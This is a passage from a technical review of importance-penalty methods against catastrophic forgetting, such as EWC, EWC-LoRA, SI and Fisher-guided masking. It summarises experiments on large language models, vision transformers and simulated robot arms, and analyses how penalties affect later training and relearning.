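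The learner needs memory because the next task could be anything. Suppose two histories leave different sets of acceptable weights, but the learner's summary is the same for both. Some future task can be solved only with weights that suit one history and not the other, and the learner can't tell which history it had. A summary of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ histories, so no fixed size is enough for every possible sequence.

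This result covers the worst case, so a small summary could still work well on tasks with a lot in common, or if it allows a little forgetting. Knoblauch and colleagues also see the result as a reason why replay tends to beat importance penalties, since stored examples let the learner check new weights against the old task instead of an approximation made at a single setting of the weights.

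## Importance penalties in large pretrained models

During new training, EWC stores three numbers for every weight: its current value, its anchor and its importance. For a model with 7 billion weights, each set takes 14 GB at two bytes per number, so the three take 42 GB. Training the whole model with Adam also requires a gradient and two running averages per weight, which take another 42 GB at the same precision. EWC therefore raises the total from 56 GB to 84 GB, slightly more than a large 80 GB graphics card can hold. A laboratory can split this data across several cards, so EWC is still possible at this size but needs more hardware.

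Lack of access to the pretraining data is a harder problem. EWC computes importance from examples of the old task, but companies that release large models usually don't release the data they trained them on. Anyone who adapts such a model has to substitute another dataset, and the penalty then protects whatever abilities the model uses on that dataset.

### Exam questions as a substitute for pretraining data

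In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) taught more Lithuanian to Google's language model Gemma 2. They used the smallest version, which has about 2.6 billion weights, and trained all of them on a tenth of the Lithuanian web text in CulturaX, a multilingual collection. They computed the empirical Fisher once, before training, and replaced the pretraining data with MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

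They trained the model at six penalty strengths: 0, $10^2$, $10^3$, $10^6$, $10^9$ and $10^{12}$. They tested each resulting model on English and Lithuanian versions of seven benchmarks, which cover school science, arithmetic, reading and common sense.

Without a penalty, average accuracy fell sharply, and the model often did worse than the original. With EWC, it kept more of its ability on all seven English benchmarks and did better on five of the seven Lithuanian ones. The exceptions were Belebele, a reading test, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. As the penalty grew stronger, the model's perplexity on English text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) returned to roughly its original level.

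The penalty raised scores on Lithuanian benchmarks even though it restricted learning from Lithuanian text. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and a model learns little of either from ordinary web pages. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped by protecting the weights that hold this knowledge.

The useful range of penalty strengths was fairly narrow. The model kept its skill at arithmetic word problems only when $\lambda$ was above $10^6$. Its Lithuanian answers, which a separate Lithuanian model scored for fluency, were good below $10^9$ and tended to get worse as $\lambda$ rose. At $10^{12}$ the model hardly changed. The best value probably lies between $10^6$ and $10^9$, but Šliogeris and colleagues tested no values in that range.

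Computing importance on MMLU limits what the penalty can protect, because MMLU's questions are in English and have short answers. The arithmetic result shows that the protection extended somewhat beyond the exam questions, presumably because different skills share many weights. But a weight that matters only for writing programs, holding a long conversation or speaking Polish might get almost no importance, and none of the seven benchmarks would detect the loss. MMLU is itself one of the seven, so only the other six test the method on questions not used to compute importance.

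The empirical Fisher adds another distortion, because it is influenced most by the many MMLU questions that a model of this size gets wrong. The usual derivation of EWC also requires the weights to minimise the loss on the dataset, and there is no reason to expect Gemma's weights to do so on MMLU. Labels drawn from the model's own predictions would suit a substitute dataset better, since the penalty would then discourage changes to the model's answers on whichever inputs were used.

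Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that using MMLU still needs a theoretical justification. They also didn't test a penalty that treats all weights equally, so their results show that tying the weights to their old values helped, but not that using MMLU led them to protect the right weights. They plan to use text generated by the model itself to represent the original task, much as French and Chater used a trained network's outputs on random inputs.

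### Importance for low-rank adapters

Most people who adapt a large model train only low-rank adapters (LoRA). The adapter for a frozen weight matrix $W$ is a correction $AB$, where $A$ is tall and thin and $B$ is short and wide. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. A rank-10 adapter for it has 81,920, about 0.5% as many, and only these need gradients and running averages.

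The obvious way to combine EWC with an adapter is to estimate the importance of each entry of its factors $A$ and $B$. This takes very little memory, but different values of $A$ and $B$ can produce the same network. Doubling every entry of $A$ and halving every entry of $B$ leaves their product unchanged, yet the penalty treats this as a large change. The two factors interact like weights in successive layers, where a penalty that ignores such interactions can be hundreds of times too large.

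Zheng's method, EWC-LoRA, trains only $A$ and $B$ but measures importance for the entries of $W$. The penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\big((AB)_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the importance of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$. For each task, the method works as follows:

1. Set $A$ to zero and fill $B$ with random numbers, so that the correction starts at zero.
2. Train $A$ and $B$ on the new task with the penalty added to the loss.
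3. Compute the empirical Fisher for every entry of $W$, using the new task's data.
4. Multiply the old importance total by 0.9 and add the new values.
5. Add $AB$ to $W$ and discard the adapter.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the adapter matrices is $\lambda M B^\top$ for $A$ and $\lambda A^\top M$ for $B$, where $M$ has entries $F_{ij}(AB)_{ij}$.

EWC-LoRA doesn't need a separate copy of the anchor, because the frozen matrix $W$ already holds the old values and $AB$ is the change from them. With adapters on every weight matrix of a 7-billion-weight model, the weights and importance values would take 28 GB instead of 42 GB. This is still twice the memory of the model alone, so measuring importance in the full weight space loses part of the memory savings from adapters.

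Zheng compared several ways of estimating importance on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes each. The network was a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs, and it had to choose among all the classes seen so far. In the table, retention is the average share of a task's best accuracy that remained at the end. New learning compares the network's accuracy on each task just after training on it with the accuracy of a model trained only on that task.

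| Importance estimate | Final accuracy | Retention | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% |
| Equal for every weight | 83.0% | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Computed once, before the first task | 83.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Separate for $A$ and $B$ | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Full weights, updated after each task | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

The equal penalty reduced forgetting but blocked so much new learning that final accuracy didn't improve. If the penalty's strength was well chosen, this is good evidence that importance estimates matter in a pretrained network. The Gemma study lacks this comparison. Measuring importance for the full weights instead of the factors gained another 1.5 points, well outside the variation between runs. Most of this gain came from learning new tasks better, as it did when Ritter and colleagues replaced the diagonal with Kronecker factors.

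Zheng attributes the poor result of computing importance only once to noise from the frozen pretrained weights. This is doubtful, because EWC-LoRA also takes gradients with respect to the full weights, and the paper proves that these equal the gradients with respect to the correction. Timing is a more likely cause. The fixed importance was computed from the pretrained network and the data of all ten tasks, including those it had yet to learn. The penalty therefore resisted changes to the weights that these tasks needed, and it did so from the first task, whereas EWC-LoRA applies no penalty until the first task is over.

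### Accuracy, memory and a missing test

EWC-LoRA scored about nine points higher on average than a plain adapter on four image benchmarks. The table gives final accuracy. The best rival is the most accurate of seven other methods that use learned prompts or adapters to limit forgetting. DomainNet mixes photographs with drawings and other styles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers often get wrong.

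| Benchmark | Plain adapter | EWC-LoRA | Best rival | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| DomainNet | 69.8% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9% | 72.9% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 65.0% |

These tests are class-incremental, the same setting in which plain EWC scored about 20% on split MNIST. Most of the improvement probably comes from the pretrained network, whose features already separate many of the classes. Even the plain adapter reached 83% on CIFAR-100.

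The comparison with rival methods may favour EWC-LoRA a little, because Zheng tried penalty strengths from 10 to $10^{10}$ on these benchmarks and chose $10^7$ for all of them, but ran the rivals with their inventors' settings where available. On ImageNet-R, EWC-LoRA was almost six points behind the best rival. Zheng suggests that the varied artistic styles in that dataset require larger changes than the penalty allows.

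Training with EWC-LoRA used about 24 GB of memory, compared with 18 GB for a plain adapter, and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra 6 GB must come from computing the importance values, because storing 86 million of them at four bytes each takes only about 0.35 GB. Computing the exact Fisher on 500 images reduced total memory to about 20 GB but lengthened training on each task from 11 minutes to 14. Accuracy was about the same, at 88.3%, but the best $\lambda$ was 100 times smaller, so again the penalty strength didn't transfer between Fisher estimates.

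The running total of importance seems to remain a good estimate over ten tasks. Zheng used the old data to recompute importance for early tasks at later weights. The ranking of weights by importance changed only mildly, although the pattern among the largest values drifted further. In a single run that kept only the latest task's importance, accuracy was still 86.6%, so successive tasks probably rely on many of the same weights.

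None of these tests measures what the network lost from its pretraining. EWC-LoRA starts its importance total at zero, so it protects only the tasks learned after pretraining, whose data were available at the time. Because the pretraining data are missing, protecting the pretrained abilities as well would require starting the total with importance estimated from a substitute such as MMLU.

### Two very different scores for EWC

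Zheng also tested EWC-LoRA on language models that learned four text-classification tasks in three orders. With T5-large, a model with about 770 million weights, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for O-LoRA, which gives each task its own adapter and discourages overlap between them. With a Llama model of about a billion weights, EWC-LoRA scored 63.1% and the best competing method 60.3%. The comparison doesn't include an adapter trained without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the penalty prevented.

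*ELLA* (Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares only its name with Ruvolo and Eaton's method, reports a much lower score for EWC on the same four datasets and the same size of T5. EWC reaches 47.9%, compared with 39.3% for an unprotected adapter. O-LoRA's scores in the two papers differ by only 3.4 points, so test difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 28 points for EWC. The cause could be the use of adapters, the penalty strength or how each program computes the Fisher. Whatever the cause, a low score for EWC in a table of baselines is weak evidence of what the method can do.

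The penalty that Das Biswas and colleagues propose is closer to EWC than it first appears. They add up all the changes that earlier tasks made to each weight, multiply this total by the new change, and penalise the square of the product:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}\big(P_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the total past change. Apart from a constant factor, this is EWC-LoRA's penalty with $F_{ij}$ replaced by $P_{ij}^2$. A weight counts as important if training on earlier tasks changed it a lot, so the method needs no extra gradients and no pass through old examples.

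It reached 79.9% with T5-large and 77.6% with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. An unprotected adapter already scored 74.9% with Llama, so there was much less forgetting to prevent than with T5-large.

Past movement can be a misleading sign of importance. If one task raises a weight by 0.1 and the next lowers it by 0.1, its net change is zero and it gets no protection, even if both tasks now depend on its value. A weight that was essential to pretraining but that no later task has moved also gets no protection.

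### Blocking updates instead of penalising them

Fisher-guided gradient masking needs no old data because it measures importance on the new task. *FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the empirical Fisher from the new data before training begins. It then sums the values for all the weights that feed each unit, since these weights jointly determine the unit's output. Training updates only the weights feeding the 30% of units with the highest totals and sets the gradients of the rest to zero.

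The masking method stores a yes or no for each unit and needs no anchor, lasting importance values or $\lambda$. However, it doesn't measure whether the weights it updates also matter to older abilities. If a weight is important to both old and new abilities, masking lets it change freely, whereas EWC would penalize changes to it.

Tan and colleagues tested masking by training a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion weights on the eight tasks of the TRACE language benchmark in sequence. General ability in the table is the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning outside TRACE.

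| Method | General ability | TRACE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Replay of stored examples | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| Masking, 30% updated | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| Masking, 50% updated | 53.8 | 49.6 |

With 30% of the weights free to change, the model kept more general ability than with any other method in the table, but it learned the new tasks less well. With 50% free to change, it did as well as EWC on TRACE and three points better on general ability. Replay matched the 50% version on general ability and did two points better on TRACE, but it requires storing old examples.

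EWC performed almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning, which matches Wiest's result on the same benchmark. One reason may be that there was little forgetting to prevent. The learning rate was a twentieth of the one in the Gemma study, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered general ability by only 1.6 points. EWC's importance values also came from earlier TRACE tasks, so they had no direct connection with the six general tests.

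It isn't clear how much of masking's success depends on the Fisher, because Tan and colleagues didn't try updating a random 30% of the weights, which would also limit the damage. The selection rule did matter, though. Grouping the weights by the input they come from, instead of the unit they feed, lowered general ability from 55.8 to 53.2 and the TRACE score from 46.0 to 43.2.

Masking also worked on a model with 7 billion weights. It beat MIGU, an earlier masking method based on the size of each layer's outputs, by about two points on both measures. That test didn't include EWC.

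### A hundred tasks in sequence

The studies so far used at most 20 tasks. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. It used three kinds of material: random pairs of symbols, facts about invented people and places, and real questions that the model couldn't answer beforehand. After the last set, the experimenters tested the model on all the questions, worded exactly as in training.

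They trained adapters throughout and tried several ways of preventing forgetting, alone and together. Replay here means training on text that the previous version of the model generated itself. Self-distillation discourages changes to the model's predictions on the new task's text. A shared adapter carries over from task to task, whereas a merged adapter is added to the main weights after each task and replaced with a new one. The table shows the share of all answers that the model still got right at the end.

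| Method | Symbol pairs | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, no protection | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence (SI) | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Self-distillation | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Merged adapters | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merged adapters | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| Replay, merged adapters and SI | 15.7% | 41.2% | 54.8% |

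Used alone, both importance penalties almost completely failed. Their strengths may have been poorly chosen, because the experimenters searched over settings for replay and self-distillation but used one fixed $\lambda$ for each penalty. For online EWC, though, a different value might not have helped much, because the penalty was already strong enough to interfere with learning and still didn't prevent forgetting. Immediately after each task, the model got only 86% of the new symbol pairs and 89% of the new invented facts right, compared with 97% and 96% without the penalty.

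SI was more useful in combination with other methods. Averaged over all the combinations of the other methods, adding SI raised final retention by 5.8 points on the invented facts and 6.3 on the real questions, while adding replay raised retention by about 19 points on both. On the symbol pairs, SI made no clear difference overall, because it raised retention by 3.4 points when the model used a shared adapter but lowered it by 2.7 when the model used merged adapters.

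The loss with merged adapters probably comes from how the program stores importance. It ties each anchor and importance value to a position in the adapter's factors and keeps them there after the merge, when new factors with different contents fill those positions.

If a single weight is 10 and an adapter has the factors 2 and 3, merging the adapter adds their product and raises the weight to 16. A new adapter then starts with a correction of zero. But the stored anchors are still 2 and 3, so the penalty is lowest when the new adapter adds 6 again and brings the weight to 22. The penalty now pulls the model towards making the same correction twice instead of protecting the first task.

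Converting the old importance values to the new factors would require information about interactions between weights, which a diagonal penalty doesn't store. EWC-LoRA avoids this problem by attaching importance to the full weights, which keep their positions after a merge. The experiments didn't combine that kind of penalty with replay and merged adapters. The combination would be worth trying, judging by SI's gains even with misplaced anchors.

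All the methods tested, including the best combinations, badly damaged the model's general ability. The original model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After learning the invented facts with replay, merged adapters and SI, it averaged 13.0%. SI had only started recording importance with the first new task, so it did not protect anything the model had learned in pretraining.

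## What the penalty does to later training

An importance penalty stays in the loss during later training, so it affects everything the network learns afterwards. Retraining a protected network can mean teaching it a new task with the penalty still on, restoring an old task it has partly forgotten, or training it with the penalty removed. Most experiments deal with new tasks. A few small ones bear on relearning old tasks, and the effect of removing the penalty follows mainly from the formula.

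### How stiffness adds up

One weight is enough to show the cost to a new task. Suppose the new loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-\theta_{\text{new}})^2$, with curvature $h$ and its lowest point at $\theta_{\text{new}}$. The penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}s(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where the stiffness $s$ is the penalty strength times the weight's importance. Their sum is lowest where

$$\theta - \theta^* = \frac{h}{h+s}\,(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta^*)$$

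The weight therefore moves only a fraction $h/(h+s)$ of the way from its anchor to its new optimum. If $h$ is 1 and every completed task adds 1 to the stiffness $s$, the weight moves half the way after one old task and a tenth of the way after nine. The avoidable loss on the new task is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so 25% of it is left at the end of training after one old task and 81% after nine.

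It can be correct for a weight to move less on later tasks. If ten tasks have equally curved losses, the best compromise is the average of their ten optima, so the tenth task should move the weight only a tenth of the way toward its own optimum. Importance values that are too high do harm because they hold a weight back without protecting anything, and these errors also add up over tasks. Online EWC's decay factor limits the total. With a factor of 0.95, the stiffness in this example levels off at 19, so the weight always moves at least a twentieth of the way to the new task's optimum.

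A real network can also learn a new task using weights that are still free. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), a stronger EWC penalty made a small network more likely to use dormant units for a new task instead of the units that had specialised in the old one. When the tasks were similar, the network could keep using the specialised units, and EWC made little difference.

The penalty doesn't slow the start of training. Its pull is zero at the anchor, so the first step is the same as it would be without a penalty. Later steps can go wrong if the stiffness is too high for the learning rate $\eta$. Gradient descent on the penalty alone gives

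$$\theta-\theta^* \leftarrow (1-\eta s)(\theta-\theta^*)$$

When $\eta s$ is 1, the weight reaches its anchor in one step. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2, each step moves it further from the anchor, and training diverges. With the new loss included, the limit becomes $\eta(h+s)=2$, so the largest stable $s$ is slightly smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the stiffness growing by 1 per task, training would become unstable after 20 old tasks.

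The most strongly penalized weight limits how high the learning rate can go before training diverges. Because all the weights usually share one learning rate, a few very large importance values can force a lower rate on the whole network, which slows down even the unprotected weights. Adam's rescaled steps mostly avoid the divergence, but a very strongly penalized weight can still oscillate around its old value.

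### Measuring the failure to learn

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, gave the cost to new tasks a name, intransigence, and a measure. They train a reference network on the data of tasks 1 to $k$ together and record its accuracy on task $k$, written $a_k^*$. Then they subtract the accuracy $a_{k,k}$ that the continual learner reaches on task $k$ just after training on it:

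$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

An intransigence of 0.07 means the learner ended up seven percentage points behind the reference. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on the old tasks from each task's earlier best, in the same units. The table gives both, with intransigence measured on the last task. CIFAR-100 was split into ten tasks of ten classes each, and MNIST into the usual five pairs of digits.

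| Test | Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, task-incremental | No penalty | 44.4% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| | EWC | 72.8% | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| | SI | 73.2% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | No penalty | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| | EWC | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| | SI | 57.6% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| The same, with 10 stored images per old class | No penalty | 73.7% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
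| | EWC | 79.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | SI | 78.7% | 0.24 | 0.05 |

On CIFAR-100, EWC scored about five points lower on the last task than training without a penalty, but it prevented 36 points of forgetting on the earlier tasks.

The task-incremental figures show the penalty's own effect better than the class-incremental figures, which are far worse. With a class-incremental intransigence of 0.77, the network misclassified most images of the last two digits immediately after training on them. The penalty's restriction on weight changes can't be the main cause, because storing ten images per old class cut intransigence to 0.22 for EWC and 0.05 for SI at the same penalty strengths. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of comparisons between old and new classes, which also hurts the network without a penalty.

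Those figures may still understate the intransigence of ordinary EWC. The table shows results for EWC++, which keeps a moving average of the Fisher information, while ordinary EWC sums it over tasks. The EWC++ penalty therefore doesn't keep getting stiffer as the number of tasks grows. But SI also sums its scores, and its intransigence was about the same as that of EWC++, so ten tasks may be too few for the build-up to matter much.

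Chaudhry and colleagues' own method, RWalk, combines the Fisher information with a score similar to SI's. Adding up this score across tasks would make the penalty more and more rigid, so RWalk averages the old score with the new one after each task. In the one-weight example, averaging would hold the stiffness at 1, and the weight would move halfway to its new optimum every time. But averaging also halves each old task's share of the score with every later task. On CIFAR-100, RWalk had an intransigence of 0.04 and an average accuracy of 74.2%.

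### A robot arm that learns twenty tasks

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly a network learned as well as its accuracy at the end of training. They trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as hammering a nail, closing a tap and pulling out a peg, and then on the same ten again, with a million time steps per task. The network had four layers of 256 units, with a new output layer for each of the 20 stages. Most results are averages over 20 runs.

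Their measure of speed, forward transfer, starts from the average success rate over the whole period of training on a task. Call this $A$ for the continual learner and $A_b$ for a network that learns the task from scratch. Forward transfer is then

$$\text{FT} = \frac{A - A_b}{1 - A_b}$$

Forward transfer is zero if earlier training made no difference to how fast the network learns a new task, and negative if the network would have learned faster from scratch. If a network trained from scratch averages 0.6 in performance over training, a continual learner that averages 0.8 has a forward transfer of 0.5, and one that averages 0.4 has −0.5.

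The learning algorithm trains a policy network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. Wołczyk and colleagues penalised changes only to the policy. When they also penalised changes to the critic under EWC, results were poor at every penalty strength they show. The critic only has to estimate reward for the current task, so protecting what it learned on earlier tasks brings little benefit and makes it harder to train.

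They computed the Fisher information exactly over possible actions, using 2,560 stored examples per task. For each movement the policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the importance of weight $i$ is the average over examples of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 + \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

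summed over the movements. If the slopes stay the same, halving $\sigma$ quadruples the importance. A confident policy therefore gets more protection, whereas a confident classifier gets less. The program also raised every importance value to at least $10^{-5}$, so no weight was completely free, which avoids the false zeros of the Atari noise test.

The table gives the results after all 20 stages. For each task, PackNet selects a small share of the weights (5% here) and freezes them permanently.

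| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

All three penalties almost eliminated forgetting, but with each of them the arm learned more slowly on average than it would have from scratch. Importance estimates clearly helped, because the equal penalty prevented as much forgetting as EWC but interfered much more with later learning, as it had on permuted digits.

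The equal penalty was also very stiff. At the chosen strength, the learning rate times the stiffness was about 200, a hundred times the stability limit for plain gradient descent. Adam kept training from diverging. But moving a weight by 0.001, roughly one Adam step at that learning rate, would produce a pull of 200 back towards the anchor, which probably outweighed much of the new task's gradient.

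PackNet's result is the best evidence that retention doesn't have to slow down new learning. PackNet freezes a few weights and leaves the rest free to change, while EWC partly restricts changes to many weights. However, PackNet requires the user to specify which task it is performing and how many tasks there will be.

EWC's effect on later learning depends heavily on the order of the tasks. Its forward transfer over the first ten tasks was close to zero in the benchmark's standard order, but averaged −0.31 over 20 random orders, compared with 0.17 without protection. Wołczyk and colleagues tested penalty strengths a factor of ten apart and chose those with the best final success rate. A weaker penalty might have allowed faster learning but more forgetting.

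Eight shorter sequences tested whether the network could use retained skills to learn a new task. In each, task A was known to help with task C, and a less helpful task B came in between. Average transfer was 0.57 when the network went straight from A to C. With B in between, it fell to 0.40 without protection and to 0.08 with EWC, which did worse than no protection in six of the eight sequences. Retaining a skill evidently doesn't guarantee that the network can use it to learn something else, at least while penalties from two earlier tasks restrict its weights.

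The exact figures may depend on flaws in the simulator. According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), the benchmark used an early version of the robot tasks, and a later version fixed problems with its reward functions. All the methods used the same rewards, so the comparison between them is less affected.

### When remembering helps the new task

A penalty can also speed up new learning if the new task contains the old one. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied agents that had learned part of a task before training on all of it. They measured performance only on the whole task.

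In one experiment, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push another object around a wall, all in a single attempt. The network could already do the last two steps, but it couldn't practise them until it had learned the first two, and by then ordinary training had overwritten them. It progressed almost the same as a network trained from scratch. With EWC, the network kept or partly recovered the later steps and learned the whole sequence much better. Two methods that used stored data did better still, and one completed all four steps in 80% of attempts.

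This looks like the opposite of the 2021 result, on much the same kind of network and robot, but the two experiments differ in what the current data leave out. In the 2021 benchmark, the old tasks no longer counted towards success on the new one, so the penalty could only hinder learning or preserve something useful by luck. In the 2024 experiment, the later steps were part of the goal, but early training contained almost no examples of them, so the penalty stood in for the missing part of the loss. Something similar may explain why EWC improved Gemma 2's Lithuanian scores.

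The chosen penalty strengths are consistent with this account. The 2021 study used 10,000 for EWC, and the 2024 robot experiment used 100. If the later search selected only for success on the whole sequence, its criterion did not favour the stronger penalties that protect unrelated tasks.

NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, was a harder test. The pretrained agent had learned to imitate a strong hand-written program, but it rarely got past the first level. The table gives average scores after further training.

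| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained agent, before further training | 5,218 |
| From scratch | 776 |
| Further training, no protection | 647 |
| With EWC | 3,976 |
| With imitation of stored expert games | 7,610 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 |

Kickstarting discourages the agent from changing its choices in the situations it currently meets. EWC scored six times as high as unprotected training but still left the agent worse than before, and its score fell in the later part of training. Some of EWC's advantage may also come from the lack of a bonus for varied actions, which Wołczyk and colleagues switched off whenever they used a protection method. That bonus could itself push an agent away from what it has learned.

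In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had practised only from the seventh room onwards and then had to play from the start. Without protection, its success in that room dropped and never fully recovered, even after it began to reach the room again. With EWC, its success there stayed close to the pretrained level. The agent with EWC also learned the whole game faster, but its score levelled off lower than without protection. The one-weight example would lead us to expect this from a penalty that stays on, because the network keeps a useful skill at first but later can't change its weights enough to improve on it.

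Wołczyk and colleagues warn that preserving pretrained behaviour can do harm if that behaviour is poor. They still recommend EWC when the new training cannot use old data or when computation is limited.

### Relearning an old task

French and Chater's curvature penalty made relearning faster as well as reducing forgetting, but they tested it only on tiny networks.

One of the eight *Continual World* sequences tests relearning. The arm learned to pull an object with a stick, then to unplug a peg, and then to pull with the stick again. Transfer to the second round of stick-pulling was 0.29 with EWC and 0.14 without protection, compared with 0.42 when no other task came in between. The penalty seems to have helped, though this is only one pair of tasks.

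The long sequence gave the opposite result. When EWC trained on the ten tasks a second time, its forward transfer was lower than on the first pass for every task, by 0.40 on average. Without protection, the drop was 0.23. EWC had barely forgotten the tasks, yet it relearned them more slowly than a new network would have learned them. A plausible reason is that penalties had accumulated from at least ten tasks, compared with two in the stick-pulling test, making the policy's weights harder to change.

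Neither is a pure test of relearning, because each time the arm got a new output layer, discarded its recorded experience and began with 10,000 random actions. Even with no penalty, forward transfer averaged only 0.38 when Wołczyk and colleagues had the arm learn a task twice in a row. With a single output layer, the average was still 0.38. It rose to 0.58 when the arm also kept its recorded experience, and to 0.61 when it still discarded that experience but skipped the random actions.

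The choice of anchor also affects relearning. In the earlier example, task A's optimum was 0, task B's was 2 and the weight settled at 1. Training on A again under a single penalty with stiffness 2 and its anchor at 1 moves the weight a third of the way back to 0. Under separate penalties anchored at 0 and 1, the weight moves two thirds of the way. Online EWC moves the anchor to the latest weights, so A's own importance resists the return to A's solution.

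Any test of relearning also needs a baseline, because forgotten material leaves traces even without a penalty. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to a language model with 1.5 billion weights. A control version of the model saw the same names and answers but never the link between them. Both versions then trained on about 3,000 other facts without review. When forgetting of the learned facts was greatest, Zhou retrained the model on each one separately.

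Over the first 16 updates, the odds of the correct answer rose by about 19% more on average for facts the model had learned before than for the controls. Full recovery took about 18% fewer updates than learning a fact the model had never seen. Learning a wrong answer to the same question beforehand gave no advantage, so the model had retained something about the particular fact. However, the model had only partly forgotten the learned facts, and they still had an advantage when retraining began. A penalty could be credited with faster relearning only if it sped up relearning by more than this.

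Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, offer a way to count such savings in bits. The network predicts the label of each example in turn, and only then trains on it. The total cost is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i|x_i)$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights after the first $i-1$ examples. A network that relearns quickly soon makes good predictions and runs up a small total. Subtracting this from the total for an untrained network gives the amount of usable information it still holds about the task. Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to several methods, including EWC and an equal penalty, and report that it gives quite a different picture of forgetting from accuracy.

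### Lost features and lost output layers

A network can fail an old task because its internal features have changed or because its output layer no longer maps them to the right answers. Retraining an output layer is quick, so the difference matters for relearning. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) separates the two causes with a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a new linear classifier on its features using the old task's data, and measures the accuracy, both before and after the network learns the new task. Any drop in accuracy shows how much less useful the features have become for the old task.

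*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that EWC and replay both keep the layers closer to the output more stable. This fits the 2024 robot experiments, in which the later layers of an unprotected network generally changed more than the early ones.

A network doesn't need stable weights to retain the old task, though. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* also constructs a case in which the features of the old and new tasks are at right angles. Training on the new task changes the output weights a great deal but leaves predictions on the old task the same. A diagonal penalty would resist these harmless changes, as in the earlier two-weight example.

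Retraining doesn't always restore the old solution. When the unprotected robot network of 2024 eventually relearned to push an object around a wall, it gave the pretrained network's actions a lower probability than it had originally. It had learned a different way to do the task, which suggests that its earlier training helped little.

### Taking the penalty away

The penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues acts only through a term in the loss, and the weights contain no sign that some of them were protected. If training continues without that term, each update depends only on the new loss, and an important weight has no more protection than any other.

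In the one-weight example, a weight with $h = 1$ and a stiffness of 9 stops a tenth of the way to its new optimum. If training continues without the penalty, the weight covers the remaining nine tenths. With a distance of 1 between the anchor and the new optimum, the combined loss on the nine old tasks rises from 0.045 to 4.5 above its minimum. Freezing also protects weights only while training enforces it. PackNet keeps a separate record of which weights to leave alone, and its protection ends when a program trains the network without using that record.

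Comparisons between EWC and unprotected training partly test how the penalty affects later training. No penalty applies during the first task, so both networks start the second in the same condition. Any difference in what they then forget comes from the penalty, not from the state of their weights when the second task began.

The effect of removing the penalty after many tasks is harder to predict. The network might forget more slowly than usual if the penalty had pushed later tasks onto separate units, or faster because the latest task still has so much loss left to reduce. An experiment could test this by removing the penalty after several tasks and counting how many steps of new training it takes for accuracy on the first task to collapse. The count should be compared with that of an unpenalised network that starts with the same accuracy on that task.

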